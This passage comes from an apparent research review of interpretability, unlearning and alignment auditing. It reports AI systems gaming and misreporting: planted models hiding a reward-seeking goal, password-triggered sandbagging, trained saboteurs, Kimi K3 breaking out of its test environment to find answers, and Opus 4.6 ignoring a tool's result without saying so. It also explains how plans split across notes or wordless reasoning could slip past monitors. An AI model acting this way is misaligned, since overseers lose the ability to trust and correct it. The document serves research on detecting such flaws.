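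Written notes can split a plan further. Suppose an agent writes "keep the old account for now" in a file, its conversation is cleared, and a fresh copy of the model reads the file the next day. The activations that contained the reason for the note no longer exist. The new copy may represent only the next step, so a probe that reads one pass at a time could find each pass harmless and miss the plan that the model and the file carry out together. Researchers could edit or delete the note, run the agent again and see whether its later actions change. This doesn't require looking inside the model, but the researchers have to suspect the note first.

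Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team thinks the field will probably shift towards models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, because the lists can hold far more information. The team expects this shift to make monitoring the chain of thought impossible. The Sokoban network already improves its plans this way, over many updates. Researchers could follow its planning because each number belonged to a square on a board they could see.

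## Locating and removing dangerous knowledge

A model's knowledge is in principle easier to target than a plan because it stays in the weights. If researchers could find the weights that hold the details of a weapon, they could delete those weights and leave the rest of the model alone. Most studies use harmless stand-ins, such as the locations of landmarks, the years of historical events or the contents of Wikipedia's biology articles.

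### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the places where a model recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
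3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried much of the needed information. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which activations bring the answer back when restored. In one example, noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring an activation raised it to 0.462, that activation would have recovered (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or half, of the lost probability.

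Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half. Most of this effect came from the neuron steps rather than attention. The researchers concluded that neuron steps in the middle layers use the subject's name to retrieve stored information about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

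To test this idea, they tried to rewrite facts. The last part of a neuron step multiplies the neurons' activity *k* by a matrix of weights *W*. It can therefore work like a lookup table, in which *k* identifies the subject and the result *Wk* contains the model's memories of it. Their editing method, ROME, changes the matrix so that one subject's key *k*′ returns a new value *v*′. Leaving out a correction that protects other memories, the new matrix is

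*W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*′)*k*′ᵀ / (*k*′ᵀ*k*′)

The added term changes the old value to the new one for the key *k*′ and has no effect for keys at a right angle to *k*′. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases on a standard test. But ordinary training of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so changing an answer is weak evidence that the researchers had found where the fact was stored.

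### Facts that change when researchers edit the wrong layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they traced the right answer and then used ROME to insert a false one at different layers. They scored each edit by how far it moved the probability *p* of the false answer towards 1:

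(*p*(after) − *p*(before)) / (1 − *p*(before))

An edit that raises *p* from 0.02 to 0.51 therefore scores 0.5.

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

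Edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. But success at almost every layer is also a problem for the idea that each fact has a single location. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, and researchers could still change them by editing other layers.

Inserting a false answer might be the wrong comparison for anyone who wants to delete knowledge, so Hase and colleagues also tried lowering the probability of the true answer, along with three other variants and three more editing methods. Across these combinations, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

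Hase and colleagues still see value in causal tracing, which had correctly suggested that edits work better on the last token of the subject than on other tokens. Their experiments also covered only short English statements and models no larger than GPT-J. But they show that researchers need to distinguish several meanings of "located". Tracing finds activations that carry a fact during one pass through the model, and these activations may combine contributions from the weights of many earlier layers. Editing finds weights that can change the answer. To delete a fact, researchers need to know every set of weights from which the model could recover it, and neither method identifies them all.

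An edit may also override a fact without erasing it. A model that now places the Space Needle in Paris could still contain the weights that used to produce "Seattle", much as a network can contain backup components that do nothing until another component fails. Whether someone can recover the original answer matters far more when it concerns a weapon than when it concerns a landmark.

### Removing knowledge after training

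Machine unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The standard test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its multiple-choice questions cover topics close to hazardous ones, with about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). A good unlearning method should lower a model's accuracy on these questions towards chance while barely changing its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

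Li and colleagues also introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It trains the model a little further to disrupt the activations at a few chosen layers on hazardous text, while keeping them close to their original values on harmless text. A setting determines how much weight the training gives to preserving the harmless activations. Researchers choose the layers, but they don't need to trace where a fact is stored. When a hazardous topic comes up, the later layers receive scrambled input, which can make the model fail the test without erasing the knowledge from its weights.

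Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a model trained in that world would have had slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards are no longer predictably different in the two worlds. If *Y* is the right answer, *θ* the weights and *U* the unlearning procedure, this means that

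*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could practically guess from the rest of what the model knows.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a test. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them. Learning the year of one event shouldn't reveal the year of another, so if the model also got better at the remaining fifth, those answers must have still been in its weights after unlearning.

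The experiments mostly used Llama 3 8B, and tested RMU and two other methods at strengths that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining on some of the facts recovered at least 88% of the earlier accuracy on the others. This slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple-choice. With four options, a model that originally scored 70% would keep 36% of its accuracy by guessing. If it recovered to 62%, it would have regained about 82% of its advantage over guessing. Still, the unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

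Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on made-up birthdays, which they first taught the model in an extra round of training. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts added this way than on knowledge from the original training. Dangerous knowledge usually comes from the original training, so tests on invented facts may be too optimistic.

Probes cannot replace this kind of test. Deeb and Roger note that probes on models treated with RMU fail to recover the answers accurately, though cleverly worded prompts can still elicit them. RMU scrambles the activations that the probes read but leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a researcher who used only probes would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

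### Newer unlearning methods

Two years later, the main result still holds. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. After a modest amount of retraining, the version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with a later variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because the unlearning had either hardly changed them, leaving nothing to regain, or damaged them so badly that they could no longer do much of anything. A developer who looked only at resistance to relearning could therefore think a badly damaged model was safe.

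Knowledge can also come back by accident. Training an unlearned model further on harmless data that does not include the forgotten material tends to bring some of that material back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the form of the sentences, as a hidden cause. A company that adapts a model with public weights to its own documents could therefore undo the unlearning.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why retraining can bring back removed knowledge. A model's activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Existing unlearning methods mostly alter the dominant directions, which retraining easily restores. A new method targets the minor directions instead. In tests on WMDP and a set of historical dates, much less knowledge returned after retraining, and the method preserved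 unrelated abilities.

That is progress, but resistance to relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that some methods deliberately make a model slower or harder to retrain, which would lower the score on a relearning test even if all the information remained. High scores before retraining can also mislead. On a test with questions about invented people, a recent method called *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting the right material and keeping the rest, compared with 0.43 for RMU, but its performance suffered when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material. The test also used the kind of facts that Deeb and Roger found easier to unlearn.

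To interpret a relearning result, researchers need to know how fast a model that had never seen the material would learn it. They can find out only by training such a model, which is practical for small models but prohibitively expensive at commercial scale.

### Deciding where a model stores what it learns

If researchers can't find all the places where a model stores a piece of knowledge, they could try to choose the place before training starts. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this. During ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a list of small corrections to all the model's weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these corrections depending on what the text is about. If corrections from texts about one subject can reach only a designated part of the network, knowledge of that subject should collect there, and researchers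 can later delete that part.

Cloud and colleagues present this as an alternative to understanding the whole model, which they say "is not necessary" if developers can control the few properties that matter most for safety, such as whether a model can deceive people or knows something hazardous. They also give a reason for intervening during training. When other researchers removed the parts of finished models that seemed most important for a concept, the models quickly relearned it. Cloud and colleagues suspect this happens because exactly the right parts are so hard to identify after training, and they cite the modest success of circuit discovery as evidence.

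In the main test, the researchers trained a language model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories and tried to remove its ability to handle stories about forests and trees. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed selected words from these stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A little further training on the other stories repaired the damage from the deletion. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method worked better than every alternative they tried, including training a model without the labelled stories. It also worked on a model with 700 million parameters.

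Routing can work better than leaving the stories out because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations of a model with 303 million parameters. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with that number too, although nobody had routed them. If a data filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. With routing, much of what the model learns from a missed document may still end up in the part that researchers will delete.

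Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the subject they want to remove, and treat three groups of text differently:

- Text that a classifier labels as belonging to the subject can change only the reserved weights. If a biology article calls for a correction of −0.2 to a reserved weight and +0.1 to an ordinary one, the training applies only the −0.2.
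- For text that is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are zero during the run, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The earlier method blocked corrections as they passed backwards through the activations, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some information from the unwanted texts reach ordinary weights.

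Shilov and colleagues first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much of it the rest of the network learned, which they called leakage. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens left it with about as much knowledge of Spanish as an ordinary model would gain from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage was lower in larger models, across a range from 8 to 64 million parameters.

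This seems to happen because the reserved weights soon become better at Spanish than the rest of the network. Training on new Spanish text then uses and mostly updates those weights, even when the text is unlabeled. Spanish is an easy case, however, because it shares few words with English and a network benefits from processing the two languages separately. Knowledge of dangerous biology overlaps with medical knowledge much more than Spanish does with English.

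The second experiment was more realistic. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and targeted the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The labels were naturally imperfect because medicine and chemistry articles also contain some biology. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter). At any given level of general ability, the model trained with masking had less biology knowledge than either.

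The researchers then retrained each model on a half-biology mixture until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data. They also included a model that was trained on all the data and then modified with RMU.

| How the researchers removed biology | Training steps to regain it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
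| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models provide a comparison that most relearning tests lack, because they had to learn most of their biology for the first time. The masked model took just as long as they did. The full training text contained roughly 137 million biology tokens. The masked model needed about two-thirds of that number to catch up, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth. Some of the masked model's slowness may reflect its slightly lower general ability. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, its relearning eventually followed the same course as the weakly filtered model's, but it was still far more robust than the RMU model.

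Masking made training on general knowledge about 5–6% less efficient. For a commercial model this would be a lot of computing power, though perhaps acceptable if it removes a serious danger. The same training run also yields two models, because developers can keep a copy with the reserved weights for trusted users, such as researchers working on defences against disease.

These experiments differ greatly from work on a commercial model. The networks were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the networks predicted biology text. They also removed a whole field of science, whereas a developer would want to remove a tiny and much less distinct part of one. This form of the targeted strategy doesn't require anyone to search for the knowledge, but someone must decide before training which knowledge is dangerous. A developer who learns of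 a new danger later will have to start again.

### Leaving the material out

A simpler approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which requires no knowledge of how the model works internally. Filtering is now common among the leading developers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, applied it to models with public weights, where it is especially attractive because users can remove almost any safeguard added later. Shilov and colleagues cite that work as evidence that filtering withstands later retraining better than unlearning does.

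The difficulty is finding the material. The classifier for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of it, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. If a training set contained 1 billion hazardous tokens, 20 million would still get through. The main argument for masking is that a leakage of 1%, which is typical of the small bilingual model, would reduce the effect of those 20 million tokens to that of 200,000. But no one has measured leakage in a model large enough for it to matter.

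Filtering and masking both work best when the unwanted knowledge comes from recognisable documents. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a case where it didn't. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, planned to publish the weights and wanted to limit the model's usefulness for cyberattacks. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding.

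Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which the model must find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. A version trained with the security data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. New training had therefore added 57.2 points, and removing the security data took away only 9.5 of them, about one-sixth.

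The test may understate the effect because the 90.5% figure counts any task the model solved within three attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the single-attempt success rate would have fallen from about 54% to 42%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are rough. In any case, a model that solves most of the tasks is still very capable of hacking.

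The removal served Moonshot's stated goal of not publishing weights that would push the absolute frontier of cyber capability. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, which is higher than the released version but lower than the version with the security data. Moonshot's goal is much weaker than making the model unable to help an attacker.

### Skills that a model can work out for itself

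Moonshot AI removed security data from only part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so its results don't show that filtering is ineffective. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original training was still there. According to Maier, the removal covered two later stages, a round of training on further text and the reinforcement learning. The filter may also have missed some material. The experiment doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had never been trained on security material.

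But the result is also consistent with the model having worked out much of the skill from harmless training. Maier reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up the later training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. To exploit a flaw in a program, someone has to understand what the code does, notice a case that its author overlooked and keep trying until something works. A good programmer needs the same abilities to fix the flaw. Filtering out every document from which a model could learn them would remove most of what makes the model useful for coding.

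Kimi K3 provides some evidence on the other side. It did well on general tests but was much worse than the leading American models at exploiting flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic blocks from giving advanced help with hacking. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of copying Claude by training on its answers. Nobody outside Moonshot has the information to settle whether this explains K3's weakness, but if it does, missing data did hold back a generally capable model, at least until much more reinforcement learning made up for it.

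The evidence is easier to understand if we distinguish facts from skills. A model can't work out the year an organisation was founded by reasoning, so deleting every trace of that fact from the weights would deprive the model of it. Deeb and Roger built their test on such facts and left out WMDP questions that depend on skill, since a model could answer those from what it still knew. Dangerous work usually requires both facts and skills. Removal should help most where success depends on obscure details that few documents contain, and least where a competent person could reconstruct the missing steps. Models will be able to reconstruct more as they get better at reasoning.

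A model can also get missing facts from outside. Shilov and colleagues note that filtered models can still use dangerous information when a user includes it in the prompt, and they expect the same of models trained with masking. An agent with internet access may be able to find the information itself. Constantin recounts that in August 2026, Kimi K3 broke out of its closed test environment and looked up the test answers online.

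## Blind searches for problems planted on purpose

In most experiments so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for, whether it was a lie, a route in Sokoban or a field of biology, but someone inspecting a new model usually doesn't. Auditing games recreate this situation. A red team trains a secret, a hidden goal or some other flaw into a model, and a blue team has to find the flaw without knowing what it is.

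A blind search for planted problems is the most direct way to measure recall, because the organisers know what they planted and can count what the searchers miss. In an ordinary audit, a team that finds two problems can't tell how many it missed. A blind search also tests the whole process, including guessing what might be wrong, choosing where to look and deciding which evidence to trust, whereas testing a probe on labelled examples skips these steps. If the organisers include some harmless models, they can also count false alarms.

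### A hidden goal and the documents behind it

Most later games build on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. Their target was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that recommended chocolate for soup. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model, it was first trained on text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The biases included the liking for chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Its hidden goal was to do whatever it believed the graders would reward.

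Three of the four teams discovered the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Some tools for looking inside the model helped, but according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could find the goal when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

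The game is therefore weak evidence that auditors can read a hidden goal from a model's activations. Outside auditors rarely have the training data, and a natural flaw may not come from any particular set of documents. More data can even make the search harder. In later experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents that could search only the early training text did better than agents that could search everything. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later training stages, where they assumed the problem had started.

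### Secrets a model will not state

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted facts instead of goals. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. A third gave advice suited to a woman or a man while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller AI model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret from a reply and the output of one extraction technique.

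The internal techniques included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the network into predictions of the next word. The main alternative was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling worked more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The internal techniques also helped in those two cases, but less than prefilling did.

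Almost no technique worked when the auditor asked directly for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without retrieving the word, so many refusals contain no trace of it. The internal techniques did better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use its secret to answer. Internal tools may work only when the model uses what it hides, as with the model that promoted Bird Labs only to business customers.

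### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute made the search harder by including harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed unless their prompt contained a password. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on a wide range of tests. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges, and its password was just a change in how the prompt indented the list of tools.

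The red team also gave two of the harmless models odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The last model, Yew, was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, and classified only one of the five correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each harmless model was underperforming, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team probably overstated its confidence, because it needed at least 90% to win, but its ranking of the models was also wrong.

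Most of the mistakes came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Deception probes would have led to somewhat better predictions, since their scores on Cedar were clearly raised across many tests. But they also fired on Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak. The team couldn't establish what the probes were detecting, so it gave them little weight. The probes flagged Cedar and the auditors still cleared it, so a detector's recall is not the recall of the whole search.

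In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. It trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much the model improved on the whole test. A model that is hiding an ability should improve far more than one that lacks it. Cedar improved so much that the team became 96% confident it was underperforming. But the team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges and lowered its estimate for Oak. The team finished with two correct answers out of five, while random guessing would average two and a half.

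Taylor and colleagues later found that a single hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. They also examined both underperforming models with sparse autoencoders and found suspicious features related to errors and hedging. But the strongest feature in the original Llama model on these tests concerned refusing unethical requests, and a team that didn't know the answer could have found that feature just as suspicious.

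Training on one example was the most effective detection method in the game, though it also caused false alarms, as when Baobab gained 10 points on a science test. Developers may not need to detect underperformance to measure dangerous abilities. Training on one example from a task restored both underperforming models' full performance on that task, so developers could train every model this way before testing it. This wouldn't reveal a hidden goal, and a model that underperformed for reasons of its own might resist the training.

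### Automated auditors

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to compare tools on a much larger scale. They planted 14 flaws, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and invented citations. They made 56 models by planting each flaw in two ways, with documents describing the behaviour or conversations demonstrating it, and using two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess.

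An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the flaw. The agent could always chat with the model, and the table shows the success rates when it also had one other tool. In three cases, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
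|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Steering towards honesty was harmful, because the steered models often confessed to problems they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. On models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by almost 4 points.

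Internal tools did help with particular flaws. In one set of models, chatting alone revealed an opposition to AI regulation in 1 run out of 16, adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and prefilling with a helper raised it to 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, a good clue that the model faked solutions by hard-coding the answers to test cases. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the flaw. Better agents might make better use of the same clues, so these results partly measure the abilities of Haiku 4.5.

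Ordinary behavioural testing can be enough when a model does not hide its flaw. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. Using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent, a researcher correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's report and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had detected incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost in its overall summary.

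### Turning activations into sentences

None of the internal tools in these games had reliably revealed a hidden goal without help from the training data. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, came closer. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study reads a text, and researchers record the activation *h* at one layer for one token.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. At one position, the prompt contains *h* in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbaliser writes four or five short snippets of text.
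3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces its own estimate of the activation, *ĥ*. It has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from.
4. Training changes both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions.

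This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early attempts produced garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The typical error is still 45–63% of the activation's typical distance from the mean, by the same calculation as for sparse autoencoders, so the descriptions leave out a great deal.

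Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model from the 2025 game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained the autoencoder on general text, without the invented documents, and gave the auditor no access to the model's training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the hidden goal in 12–15% of runs with the new method and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other internal tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description of this as a known bias of reward models.

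This is better evidence than the original game that an auditor can read a hidden goal from activations, but the auditor still missed it in about six runs out of seven. If the runs were independent, 20 runs with a 13.5% chance of success each would have about a 95% chance of finding the goal at least once, compared with 46% if each run had a 3% chance. But the runs may fail for the same reason, and someone would have to recognise the one correct report among 20.

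The test also wasn't completely blind. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for the graders' biases. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

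Auditors would also need to inspect many modified versions of a model, and training an autoencoder for each would take a lot of computing power. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an existing autoencoder loses little explained variance on a lightly retrained copy of its model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders trained for the original models named the secret word of retrained copies at 14–27% of token positions. However, the retrained copies constantly hint at their word, so the verbaliser might sometimes guess it from the surrounding text, which it can partly recover from the activation.

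### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was really Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

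In another case, Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer in advance and ignored the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this by showing a stronger path from the earlier calculation than from the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

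The method also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than it said so in writing. In one test, the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one of the method's descriptions read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure such awareness, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of them referred to a test. They counted 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% from real conversations. In the destructive coding test, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

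Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. It also fell or stayed the same when they made prompts more realistic, though several of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The measure also missed cases on the blackmail test, where it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The 50 random tokens rarely included the sentence in which the model stated its suspicion, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion either.

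### When the description is made up

The descriptions often contain invented details. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several tokens. They found this by comparing claims with the text, which can't be done for claims about what a model is thinking.

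In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training objective itself, because a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is true. They apply this to evaluation awareness. The checks show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but that state could be a response to artificial prompts or the format of benchmarks rather than a belief about being tested.

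This objection is less serious where independent evidence exists. For example, the training examples behind the Russian replies were real, whatever errors the descriptions contained. The objection is more serious for claims about beliefs and intentions, which matter most in a search for deception.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide evidence that reconstruction can improve while descriptions become less useful. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Results on all the tests improved early on. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and about when the author of a text had lived.

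One of their tests resembles a question an auditor might ask: whether a misleading hint caused a model's wrong answer. Qwen3-8B answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a mark showed the right option, except in the last question, where it showed a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a description whether the mark had misled it. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. The researchers suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

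Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones near the end of training. Applying both throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can verify from the text, so it may not make claims about a model's motives more accurate.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws can leave unusually clear traces because they come from brief, narrow training. Cywiński and colleagues first trained their secret-word and user-gender models only on examples related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made internal techniques look unrealistically good at finding the words. They then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated conversations mixed in. A flaw that developed gradually over months of varied training might leave a fainter trace.

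Success also depends heavily on how the red team plants the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the same 14 flaws with different planting methods. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models that had learned the flaws from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% on models that had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training. Because the planting method can change the rate this much, researchers can't assume that any of these rates applies to flaws that nobody planted.

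The searchers in that benchmark also had an advantage, because every model had a flaw and they could make ten guesses. If an auditor made ten guesses about a model with no flaw, all ten would be false alarms. The British game was closer to a real audit in that it included three harmless models, and its blue team did far worse.

Natural flaws could also be easier to find in some ways. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models had learned directly when to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that underperformed without such training might have to reason about when to do so, and a monitor could detect that reasoning. Like the prepared examples of lying, a planted habit may also have little in common with deliberate deception.

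Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies are a rare case where an internal method helped explain a flaw nobody had planted, but the researchers already had a visible symptom to investigate.

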